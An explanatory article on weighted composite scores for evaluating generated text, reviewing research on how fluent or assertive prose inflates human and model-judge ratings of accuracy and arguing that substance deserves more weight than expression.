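# Weighted composite scoring of generated text, and how much fluency should count

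## What a composite quality score is

A composite score is a single number that represents the quality of a text. An evaluator scores the text separately on several qualities, called dimensions, such as accuracy and fluency, and then combines those scores with a formula. Researchers use composite scores to rank systems that write reports, summaries or essays. Developers also use them to pick the best of several drafts or to train the writing model.

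*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical composite score called RACE, which grades the long reports that AI research agents compile from web searches. RACE covers four dimensions, which are comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. For each research task, a language model writes detailed criteria and sets each dimension's weight. It then scores the report alongside a reference report, and the grade is the weighted average of the four scores.

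### Rubrics, raters and judges

A rubric is a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. Many rubrics also describe the points on the scale. *DynamicBench* (2025), a test of report writing, scores completeness from 1 to 10. A 1 or 2 means the report lacks most of the necessary elements, and a 3 or 4 means it has only some basic ones. *CriticGen* (2026) replaces the fixed rubric with one that a model writes for each question and answer, so the levels of its 0-to-5 scales describe mistakes that answer might contain.

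Human raters, or annotators, are people who apply a rubric. A model judge is a language model that does the same work. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines this work broadly to include giving a score, choosing between two texts, ranking a longer list or writing a critique. In *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao consider human judgement expensive and slow, but the gold standard for nearly all generated text. Human assessment is even more expensive for research reports, and Liu and Zhong's team, whose raters all held doctorates or were studying for them, consider it prohibitively so.

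A rater can score one text by itself (pointwise scoring) or compare two and pick the better one (pairwise comparison). A weighted formula needs numbers, so it normally starts from pointwise scores. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pointwise scores matter most for uses such as grading and feedback, which require an absolute judgement. A pairwise comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether either text is good.

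Recent results differ on whether it is more reliable to compare texts or to score each one alone. Liu and colleagues found that model judges without an expert rubric were better at picking the stronger report when they compared reports than when they scored them separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that a model judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. About 35 per cent of the pairwise preferences then flipped, compared with 9 per cent of the preferences that came from separate scores. Both findings can be true, because putting two texts side by side makes small differences visible, including differences of tone that have nothing to do with the criterion. Among the reports with RACE grades, Liu and colleagues also kept only groups in which at least three of the four dimension scores agreed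 with the overall result, which excluded any report that owed its win to readability alone.

The usual formula for the composite is a weighted sum:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the score on dimension i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1, which keeps C on the same scale as the individual scores if those share a scale. If accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and fluency a weight of 0.2, an extra point of accuracy adds 0.4 to C and an extra point of fluency adds 0.2. Two extra points of fluency therefore make up for one lost point of accuracy, a trade called compensation. A weighted sum always allows compensation, while some other ways of combining scores restrict it.

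### Substance and expression

Celikyilmaz and colleagues separate dimensions that concern the content of a text from those that concern "how it is being said". Accuracy, coverage and reasoning belong to content, while organisation, fluency and style belong to expression. Fluency in this narrow sense is how smoothly and grammatically a text reads, whether or not it is true. Their survey also gives a rough way to tell the two groups apart, which is that a rater can often judge expression without background material but needs the original article to check a summary's accuracy.

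A summary can score high on fluency and low on consistency with its source, or the reverse. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts scored machine summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. One article was about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist filmed him. A summary that seemed to have the tourist falling over, and the incident "caught on a manhole cover", averaged 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another got the facts right but repeated words ("camera camera camera"), and averaged 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency.

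Other qualities are harder to classify as expression or substance, coherence most of all. In SummEval, coherence means that the summary has a sensible structure and builds from sentence to sentence, which is mostly expression. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022), it means that a continuation agrees in meaning and fact with the passage before it, which is substance. The instructions for the model judge in *HumaniBench* (2025) combine both in one score from 0 to 100, which covers smooth transitions, absence of contradictions, orderly structure, and grammar good enough to follow. A text could lose 20 points for contradicting itself or for jumping between topics, and a reader couldn't tell which from the score alone.

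Clarity also depends on both the prose and the argument, since an unclear sentence may be clumsy, or the writer may have had nothing definite to claim. One of the definitions of readability in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) covers both by requiring a text to be "well-written, logical and clear". Organisation is easier to classify because it mainly helps the reader, although in a proof or a causal explanation the order of the steps is part of the reasoning.

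Rubrics group qualities differently. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), which grades business research reports, counts structure, coherence and fluency as readability and takes an unweighted average of its components. *CriticGen* also groups coherence with fluency, but it has a separate category for contradictions and conclusions that do not follow. *CriticGen*'s grouping seems better because it scores smooth transitions under organisation and faulty logic under reasoning, so each fault lowers only one component score.

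Raters may struggle to apply even well-defined criteria consistently. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports agreement between annotators of about zero in its own earlier experiments with SummEval's four criteria, and it keeps only coherence and consistency. Agreement among SummEval's expert raters was higher, rising from 0.41 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect after a second round in which they revisited their disagreements. Some of the difficulty may come from the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality shifts the scores for others.

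### Where the split comes from

The distinction is older than any of these systems. In ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), the psychologist John B. Carroll compared three human and three machine translations of a Russian book. Raters scored intelligibility and fidelity to the original separately, each on a nine-point scale. They judged intelligibility without seeing the original. For fidelity, they first took what meaning they could from the translated sentence, then read the original (or a careful English version of it) and rated how much meaning it added, with a higher rating indicating a less faithful translation.

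Carroll regarded the two qualities as conceptually independent, but the averaged ratings correlated very highly, and only a few individual sentences were judged differently on the two scales. A likely reason is that the machine translations of the time were bad enough that garbled wording also obscured the meaning. Weights make little difference when the systems that do well on one quality also do well on the other.

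By the 1990s the terms were adequacy and fluency. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how a US defence research agency tested translation systems. For adequacy, English speakers read a professional translation in short fragments and rated how much of each fragment's information appeared in the machine's version. For fluency, they rated whether each sentence read like good English, without seeing the correct translation. The organisers converted both sets of five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Among the systems translating from French, IBM's Candide scored close to the leader, XLT, on fluency (0.524 against 0.554) but well below it on adequacy (0.638 against 0.786).

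Five-point scales for fluency and adequacy became standard. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives a typical version, in which fluency runs from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English" and adequacy from none of the meaning to all of it. Raters are told to ignore the quality of the English when they judge meaning, and to watch for otherwise correct sentences with one crucial word wrong, such as "convicted" in place of "acquitted". The large annual translation contests soon moved to ranking, because raters struggled to tell "most" of the meaning from "much" of it. Ranking improved agreement between raters, as *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) recounts, but it didn't record how far apart two translations were.

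Summarisation researchers independently came to score content and linguistic quality separately. *Overview of DUC 2005* (Dang) describes a contest in which 32 automatic systems wrote 250-word answers to complex questions from sets of news articles. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave each summary one score for content and five for linguistic quality: grammar, repetition, clear reference, focus, and structure. In earlier years the content score had also reflected readability, but NIST changed the definition because a mixed score could not measure content directly. NIST did not publish a score that combined content and linguistic quality.

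One of the 32 systems was a baseline that copied the first 250 words of the most recent article. A journalist had written those words, so they read well. The baseline ranked first on four of the five measures of linguistic quality and fourth on the other, grammar, but it ranked 29th on content. The system that ranked first on content ranked last on grammar. The weights in a combined score would have determined which of these two systems ranked higher.

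### Two reports and a crossover

Suppose two systems each write a report on the same question, and a rater scores both reports from 0 to 10 on each of five dimensions. Report A is enjoyable to read but gets important facts wrong, while Report B is accurate but rather hard to read.

| Dimension | Group | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | Substance | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | Substance | 7 | 7 |
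| Reasoning | Substance | 6 | 7 |
| Organisation | Expression | 9 | 6 |
| Fluency | Expression | 10 | 5 |

With equal weights of 0.2, A scores 7.2 and B scores 6.8, so the less accurate report wins. To see why, average each group. On substance A has 5.67 and B has 7.67, a lead of 2 points for B. On expression A has 9.5 and B has 5.5, a lead of 4 points for A. Now let e be the share of the weight that goes to expression, with 1 − e left for substance. A's lead in the composite is then

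4e − 2(1 − e) = 6e − 2,

which is positive only if e is greater than one third. At exactly one third the reports tie at 6.94. Below that B wins, and above it A does.

Equal weights are also a choice about how much expression should count. Two of the five dimensions measure expression, so it gets 40 per cent of the weight, which is past the crossover. That share also depends on how finely somebody happened to divide the rubric. If fluency is replaced with two dimensions, grammar and style, and each report gets its old fluency score on both, expression has half the weight and A's lead grows from 0.4 to 1.17, although neither report has changed.

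The one-third figure is specific to this pair of reports and assumes equal weights within each group. If accuracy counts for half of substance, with coverage and reasoning at a quarter each, B's lead on substance widens to 2.75 points and the crossover moves to about 41 per cent. B would then win narrowly at 60 per cent for substance and 40 for expression. When two texts are closely matched, the crossover can fall near 50 per cent. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists scored English-to-Russian translations from a 2024 contest for accuracy and fluency, each out of 100. The best machine system, Dubformer, scored higher than the human translation on accuracy (83.65 to 80.81) and lower on fluency (84.08 to 87.08). With equal weights, the human translation wins by less than a tenth of a point, but Dubformer wins if fluency's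 weight falls below about 49 per cent.

Some rubrics in use give expression far more than one third of the weight. The 100-point rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), which adapts a Korean framework for assessing writing, has 40 points for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression. If fluency stood in for all 50 expression points, Report A would beat Report B by 8.17 to 6.17. Such weights may be defensible for a school essay, where the writing is much of what the teacher wants to test. For a research report, they would fit what *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) labels "miscalibrated weighting", in which a response can earn an implausibly high score while failing a core requirement of the task.

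## How fluent prose raises judgments of content

A small weight on expression limits the points that fluency can add to a composite score directly. Fluency may also add points indirectly, by leading a rater to give higher marks for accuracy, coverage or reasoning. Those extra marks are weighted as substance, so lowering the weight on expression does not remove them.

The two reports from the earlier example show how much a modest bias could matter. Suppose the rater shifts each substance score part of the way towards the same report's fluency score, and let h be that part. If h is 0.2, Report A's accuracy score of 4 becomes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. A's average for substance rises from 5.67 to 6.53. B's falls from 7.67 to 7.13, because its fluency score is only 5. B's lead on substance is now

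2(1 − h) − 5h = 2 − 7h,

which comes to 0.6 points when h is 0.2 and disappears when h is about 0.29. A now wins if expression has more than 13 per cent of the weight, where before it needed more than a third. With 80 per cent of the weight on substance and 20 on expression, B wins by 7.23 to 6.43 on unbiased scores, but A wins by 7.13 to 6.81 on the biased ones. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and none of the experiments below measured h directly.

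### Easy reading and judged truth

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a person takes in information. It covers more than the fluency scored in a rubric, since clear print and familiar facts are also easy to process.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easier-to-read ones more often. The effect was small, roughly 0.13 standard deviations.

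The effect of perceptual fluency on judged truth may be fragile. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied colour contrast in two online studies and found no effect on judged truth. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier. After pooling their results with earlier ones, they doubted that the effect is as robust as researchers had thought.

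Colour contrast is a poor stand-in for fluent prose because it changes how easy a statement is to see, not how easy it is to understand. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) varied both kinds of ease at once in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*. In their first experiment, 264 people read 28 trivia statements online and then rated 56, half of which restated the earlier ones in different words. Some participants rated how true the statements seemed, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the others rated how pretty they looked. Truth ratings averaged 4.52 for restated content and 4.09 for new content, compared with 4.36 for high contrast and 4.26 for low contrast. In a second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned only afterwards which of the two ratings to give. Restating the content raised judged truth by 0.82 points, and high contrast raised it by 0.24.

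Understanding seems to matter more than legibility when people judge truth. But repeating a fact is different from writing it well, and psychologists disagree about whether repetition makes a claim more believable through ease or through memory. Vogel and colleagues cite earlier research that is closer to style, which found that people believe aphorisms more readily when they rhyme.

### Lecturers and translations

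A lecture is more like a report than a line of trivia is, and researchers can test what the audience learned from it. Times Higher Education reported on one such experiment by Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney (2013). Students who watched a fluent lecturer thought they had learned more than students who watched a disfluent one, and they rated the lecturer as better prepared and more effective. But they barely outperformed the other group on a later test. The researchers concluded that "lecture fluency did not significantly affect the amount of information learned".

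Later studies have disagreed mostly about whether a lecturer's fluency affects learning, and less about whether it raises students' impression of how much they learned. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues) reached the same conclusion as the original experiment. *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) reported that fluency can also affect what students learn. If so, part of the higher rating for a fluent lecturer is deserved. The same could hold for a report, because readers may learn more from text that is easy to follow, but that would be a benefit of good expression and not evidence that the content is accurate.

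Fluency and accuracy are easier to separate in translation, because a sentence can read perfectly and still differ in meaning from the source. In the pilot study *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) examined how users' trust in a translation system changed after they saw bad translations among good ones. Users reacted strongly against translations that read badly, but were much less concerned about those that got the meaning wrong.

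### Confident chatbot answers

In 2023 and 2024, several teams ran similar tests on chatbot answers. The models they used are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the test designs are still informative.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from five language models. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously or with authority, or in simple or complex language. Paid crowdworkers, who were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked 1,500 responses for factual and other errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

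| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---:|---:|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd found fewer errors than the authors in every style, especially in the most confident one. It reported errors at 57 per cent of the authors' rate in cautious responses and at only 9 per cent in assertive ones. The assertive responses therefore looked the most accurate to the crowd, although the authors found twice as many errors in them as in the cautious ones. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

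These percentages rest on few cases. If the 300 responses were divided evenly, each style had about 60, so the gap between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent is only a handful of responses. The paper also acknowledges that its authors' own checks were not strictly unbiased. Assertiveness isn't fluency, since a hesitant sentence can be grammatical, but it is part of expression, and it shifted a judgement that was supposed to concern only facts.

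Overall quality scores had a related weakness. In a separate experiment with 900 responses, one group of workers marked errors and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less. Across the responses with varied styles, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, although some responses may have seemed more assertive because they were better.

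### False answers against ungrammatical ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors deliberately, whereas Hosking's team varied the tone and counted the errors that followed. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited by hand the answers that had not followed instructions. Some versions contained factual errors, while others were accurate but read as if a learner of English had written them. Each kind of answer came in two lengths, about 100 and 50 words.

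The study compared every version with every other on all 40 questions, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. A group of 377 crowdworkers judged all of them, as did two models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the study calls experts, judged a sample of 200.

Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. The expected share of wins for A over B depends on the difference between their ratings:

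E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50 per cent, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
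| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Both model judges rated answers with major factual errors above accurate but ungrammatical ones. GPT-4's ratings imply that it would choose the false answer about 63 per cent of the time, and Claude-1's imply 61 per cent. The experts preferred the accurate answers, and their ratings imply that they would choose them 78 per cent of the time. The crowd also rated the false answers higher, but only by 10 rating points, which implies a nearly even split.

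GPT-4 did penalize falsehoods, rating answers with major factual errors 621 points below the correct answer, but it rated answers with bad grammar 711 points below. The comparison depends heavily on how bad each fault was. One false answer recommended "drinking 10 cups of coffee a day" against stress, and one ungrammatical answer began "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation". Milder grammatical mistakes might have lowered the rating less than the major errors did. GPT-4 rated answers with spelling mistakes far above those with major errors.

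Length had a separate effect. GPT-4 preferred long answers with several minor errors (1206) to short correct ones, and the crowd preferred even answers with major errors to short ones. Raters may have a reason to reward detail, but a longer answer can also just look more thorough.

### Style and the model judges of 2024

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied the judge in Arena-Hard-Auto, a test that ranks chatbots by how often a model judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's. They asked the judge for an overall preference and for separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The instructions did not rank the five criteria. They then calculated how closely the chatbots' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, and averaged the results over four judges.

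| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---:|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A correlation of 0.999 could mean that style determined the judge's overall opinion, or that the judge formed that opinion first and then gave a style score to match. Correctness also had a high correlation, as one would expect if a general impression affected the scores on most of the criteria.

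The second experiment is more useful here because it changed the answers. Feuer and colleagues altered the top-scoring chatbot's answers in four ways and measured how much of its score it lost. An obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96 per cent, and compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63 per cent. Changing one salient fact in each answer lowered it by only 13 per cent, and making the prose as repetitive as possible lowered it by 8 per cent.

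The judge, GPT-4o mini, clearly penalized sarcasm more than a factual error, but the comparison was unequal because a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence, whereas the factual change affected one. Heavy compression may also remove detail, which the judge would be right to penalize. Dull, repetitive prose was penalized less than a wrong fact. The results therefore support the narrow conclusion that an unwelcome tone could ruin an answer's evaluation when a serious error could not, but not a general rule that any fault of style outweighs any fault of substance.

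The four judges in the first experiment, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so their results cannot settle how strong the bias is in current models. The 2025 experiment by Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues with reworded answers suggests that the bias persisted in later models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and still list a tendency to "overvalue fluent but weak reasoning" as a possible bias. They also found that model judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts in studies that compared the two. A judge can overvalue fluency and still agree with experts if, in most of the texts it sees, the prose and content are either both good or both bad.

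### DREAM and flawed research reports

Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon Web Services, argue in *DREAM* that existing methods for scoring long research reports reward fluent prose and tidy citations even when the content is wrong or out of date. They call this the "Mirage of Synthesis" and attribute it to the judge lacking abilities that the system that wrote the report has, such as searching the web. Their alternative, DREAM, uses an agent with search tools as the judge.

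In DREAM, an agent first researches the question and writes criteria for it, independently of any report. To measure coverage of key information, it turns the essential facts into yes-or-no questions, and a report's score is the share it satisfies. To measure reasoning quality, it writes probing questions, each with a plan for extracting the report's argument and checking it against outside sources. A model judge then goes through the coverage checklist, and an agent carries out the reasoning plans, starting from 10 points and deducting for logical gaps, unsupported inferences or counter-evidence that the report ignored.

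The other metrics are the same for every question. To score factuality, DREAM extracts the 30 most important claims and searches for evidence in neutral terms. For a claim that inflation dropped to 2 per cent, for instance, it searches for the current inflation rate, so that the wording of the search does not favour confirmation. It collects passages for and against each claim and computes

F = (S + 0.5P) / (S + P + C),

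where S, P and C are the numbers of supported, partly supported and contradicted claims. Claims that it cannot verify drop out of the formula, so a report loses nothing by making them. Further metrics cover the citations, the reputation of the sources and the quality of the writing.

People rated the criteria on qualities such as relevance and clarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coverage questions averaged 0.92 and the reasoning questions 0.93, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 for criteria from a language model without tools.

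The first test, which looked at reasoning flaws, used 10 questions, such as how a heatwave next month would affect demand for ice cream. For each question, an open-source research agent wrote a sound report and a flawed report from the same source material. The flawed report contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences or cherry-picked evidence, but it read just as fluently. Ben Avraham and colleagues then scored both reports with DREAM and with RACE, the older composite.

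The flawed reports' RACE scores were lower than those of their sound counterparts by a median of about 9 per cent (mean 10.9), though several flawed reports scored higher. DREAM's reasoning score fell by a median of about 40 per cent (mean 35.2).

Weighted averaging explains part of that gap. RACE also covers comprehensiveness, instruction-following and readability, which the flaws may not have affected. RACE sets its weights separately for each task, but if all four dimensions start with equal scores and the one that covers reasoning has, for example, 30 per cent of the weight, a 40 per cent fall in its score lowers the composite by only 12 per cent. A fall of 9 or 11 per cent is therefore less damning than a comparison with 40 per cent suggests. The more worrying result is that some flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones, which weighted averaging cannot explain.

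The test also did not measure an effect of fluency, because every report was fluent. It shows that RACE missed flaws in fluent reports. Showing that the fluency hid those flaws would have required a comparison with clumsy reports that had the same flaws.

**Outdated information.** For 20 questions with fast-changing answers, the agent wrote one report with current information and two with artificial cut-off dates. To enforce the cut-offs, the researchers added instructions to the agent's prompt and removed later pages from its search results.

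| Latest information available | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight | DREAM coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 2025 | 50.02 | 50.54 | 79.35 |
| January 2025 | 50.04 | 48.78 | 44.80 |
| January 2024 | 44.81 | 41.68 | 22.34 |

RACE comprehensiveness scores barely reflected the loss of eleven months of news. Between the current report and the one from January 2025, the score rose for 10 of the 20 questions and fell for the other 10, while DREAM's coverage score fell for 18. On the question about the current pope and his policies, RACE comprehensiveness rose from 48.29 to 53.80 and then to 55.75 as the information got older, while DREAM's coverage score dropped from 64 to zero.

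Single questions have a large effect on the averages. On the question about a US Bitcoin reserve, the RACE comprehensiveness score rose from 48.34 to 79.21 with the earlier information. Without that question, the average would have fallen slightly, from 50.1 to 48.5. The reports from January 2024 did score lower on RACE, but one question, on the civil war in Sudan, scored exactly zero on all three measures, which looks more like a failed report than a poor rating. Leaving it out reduces the fall in comprehensiveness from 5.2 points to 2.9.

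The criteria explain most of the difference between the methods. For a question about the deadline for TikTok's sale in the United States, RACE required only that the report give the deadline, while DREAM's checklist required the date 23 January 2026. A report with old information can meet RACE's criterion by giving an outdated deadline, but it must fail DREAM's. The sharp decline in DREAM's scores is therefore partly due to its design, though that design is sensible for questions about current affairs.

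**False claims with matching citations.** The last test used 15 pairs of claims, each with a true version citing a reliable source and a false version citing a source that supported it. One false claim, citing a creationist website, was that humans and dinosaurs lived at the same time about 6,000 years ago. The researchers gradually replaced true claims with false ones. DREAM's factuality score fell steadily, but the score from FACT, a companion to RACE that checks whether sources support the claims that cite them, did not change.

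FACT should do this if it works correctly, because the false claims matched their sources. The scoring systems received the claims as a list rather than in a report, so prose could not have influenced the results. The test does show that good citations cannot replace checking the facts.

All three tests are small, and the authors designed both the tests and the method that did well on them, choosing faults that DREAM is meant to catch. Independent researchers might also find reports that RACE scores correctly and DREAM doesn't, such as a sound report that answers the question in another way and so omits a fact on the agent's checklist. Both methods could identify good prose, and they largely agreed on writing quality but disagreed over content. Across 300 reports, DREAM's writing-quality ranking and RACE's readability ranking had an average correlation of 0.6, where 1 means the same order.

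### Why it happens

Results like these could come from a halo effect, an inability to check facts, or a reasonable use of fluency as evidence. The three are easy to confuse because in each case a fluent text scores higher for substance than it should.

A halo effect can mislead even a rater who is able to judge the content correctly. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written for a different request. An irrelevant response can still be factually accurate, and the instructions asked workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers nevertheless marked more factual errors and more contradictions in the irrelevant responses. This shows that raters' impressions of one quality affect their scores for others, but it doesn't show that fluency has this effect, because relevance is part of substance.

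In a follow-up, Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Neither the correct answers nor the ungrammatical ones contained factual errors, yet GPT-4 rated the correct ones at 1200 for accuracy and the ungrammatical ones at 1018. Factual errors also influenced the language ratings. Answers with major factual errors but no language errors got 995 for language, against 1415 for the correct ones. The experts showed both tendencies more weakly. GPT-4 gave each judgement in a separate query, so it could not have adjusted one score to match another in the same reply. However, bad grammar can obscure meaning, and the definition of language included coherence and tone, so some of the overlap may be legitimate. Asking about accuracy separately did at least correct the order of the false and ungrammatical answers, since the false ones scored only 794.

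A rater who cannot check the facts has no correct judgement for the prose to distort, and so falls back on whatever is visible. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people judging truth in general may use a weak cue when they lack a better one. Time matters as well as knowledge. Hosking's workers earned 60 pence for checking two responses for seven kinds of error, and their median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they spent less than three minutes on it. But the experts in Wu and Aji's study took about two minutes for each comparison and still caught far more errors than the crowd did.

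Search tools should help with this problem, and DREAM's factuality score is an example. It is less clear that they would correct a halo effect. A judge can find a circular argument without any outside source, so a lack of search cannot fully explain RACE's weak response to the flawed reports.

Finally, the rater may be making a fair inference, because people who write clearly may also tend to know their subject. If 70 per cent of the well-written essays in a class were accurate but only 40 per cent of the clumsy ones, a teacher with no time to check would do better to trust the well-written ones. Unkelbach argues similarly in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) that people believe fluent statements because they have learned that such statements are more often true. Participants trained on statements for which the opposite held began to judge fluent statements as less likely to be true. This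 supports the idea that people learn to use fluency as a clue to truth, but it does not show whether good writers know more.

Fluency stops being a useful clue to accuracy when every text comes from a language model, because almost all of them are fluent. Only about 1 per cent of the responses in Hosking's first experiment had errors of grammar or spelling, so fluency could hardly separate the accurate ones from the rest. Other features of style may still indicate accuracy, but not always in the direction a reader expects. Hosking and colleagues counted fewer factual errors in responses with complex language than in those with simple language, and about twice as many in assertive responses as in cautious ones.

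## Why substance usually gets the larger weight

Rubrics for factual writing usually give substance more weight than expression. Four arguments are common: readers come to a report for its content, false statements do more damage than awkward ones, fluent prose has become easy to produce, and fluency already influences raters' other scores. The last argument is the weakest, although the experiments on rater bias may make it look the most obvious.

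### What the reader wants from the text

People usually read a report to learn something or make a decision. Suppose the two reports from the earlier example compare suppliers, and a manager will sign a contract based on one of them. If Report A has the wrong price, the manager can't get the right one from it, however smoothly it reads. The manager can still get the right price from Report B's clumsy sentences, with some rereading.

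For a reader who wants information, fluency helps only by conveying content, so its value depends on whether the content is correct. In a report full of errors, extra fluency may do harm because readers will absorb the errors more easily. A weighted sum gives a point of fluency the same value in every report, whether or not the content is correct. Giving substance a larger weight is a rough way to allow for this, but the argument isn't enough to determine how much larger the weight should be.

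### Errors that readers miss

Faults also differ in what they cost. Let q be the chance that a reader notices a fault, r the cost of repairing it and m the cost of missing it. The expected cost is

qr + (1 − q)m.

Suppose a reader notices nine in ten awkward sentences, spends a minute fixing each one, and loses two minutes to each one they miss. An awkward sentence then takes an average of 1.1 minutes of the reader's time. Suppose the same reader notices only three in ten false figures, spends 20 minutes correcting each one, and loses five hours to each one they miss. A false figure then takes an average of 216 minutes, 210 of which come from errors the reader misses. These numbers are invented, but the gap would remain large even if they changed a lot.

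Prose is also easier to fix than accuracy. A quick rewrite that raised Report B's fluency from 5 to 9 would lift its equally weighted score from 6.8 to 7.6, above Report A's 7.2. Raising Report A's accuracy would take new research.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested what readers notice and what happens when they miss an error. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. In each of four rounds, visitors saw a Spanish message about a place in the museum and its English translation, judged the translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place. The translations in the second and third rounds contained errors. One of them turned a message about stepping on letters and signs in many languages into "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct picture showed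 characters on the floor, and the other showed sticky notes on a wall.

The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed bad English but not wrong meanings, and the 63 with none noticed neither. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. In the researchers' model, the main effect of a misleading translation corresponds to about one-ninth the odds of a correct choice.

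The experiment cannot show that bad prose is harmless, because Xiao and colleagues chose fluency errors that did not affect the choice of picture. It also suggests that readers may not always notice awkward prose. Visitors who did not know Spanish overlooked bad English that other English speakers had noticed when the researchers checked their materials.

The harm errors cause is the strongest reason to give substance more weight when those errors stay hidden for a long time. It matters less for text the reader can test at once, such as a short script.

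### Fluent prose has become cheap

Before language models, good writing took time and skill, so it was some evidence of a careful author. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative only if capable people can produce it with less effort than others.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com were tailored to the job. Before language models, an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. More tailored applications reflected more effort, and effort predicted that the worker would complete the job.

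After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, which no longer predicted successful completion. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent after an AI writing tool arrived, and that employers turned to work histories instead.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Tailoring is closer to relevance than to fluency, but the same reasoning applies to any quality that a writer can get from a model with almost no effort.

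Academic papers show a similar change. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and measured the complexity of their prose by sentence and word length. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The preprint data end in June 2024, and the researchers inferred AI use from abstracts, so they do not claim to show cause and effect.

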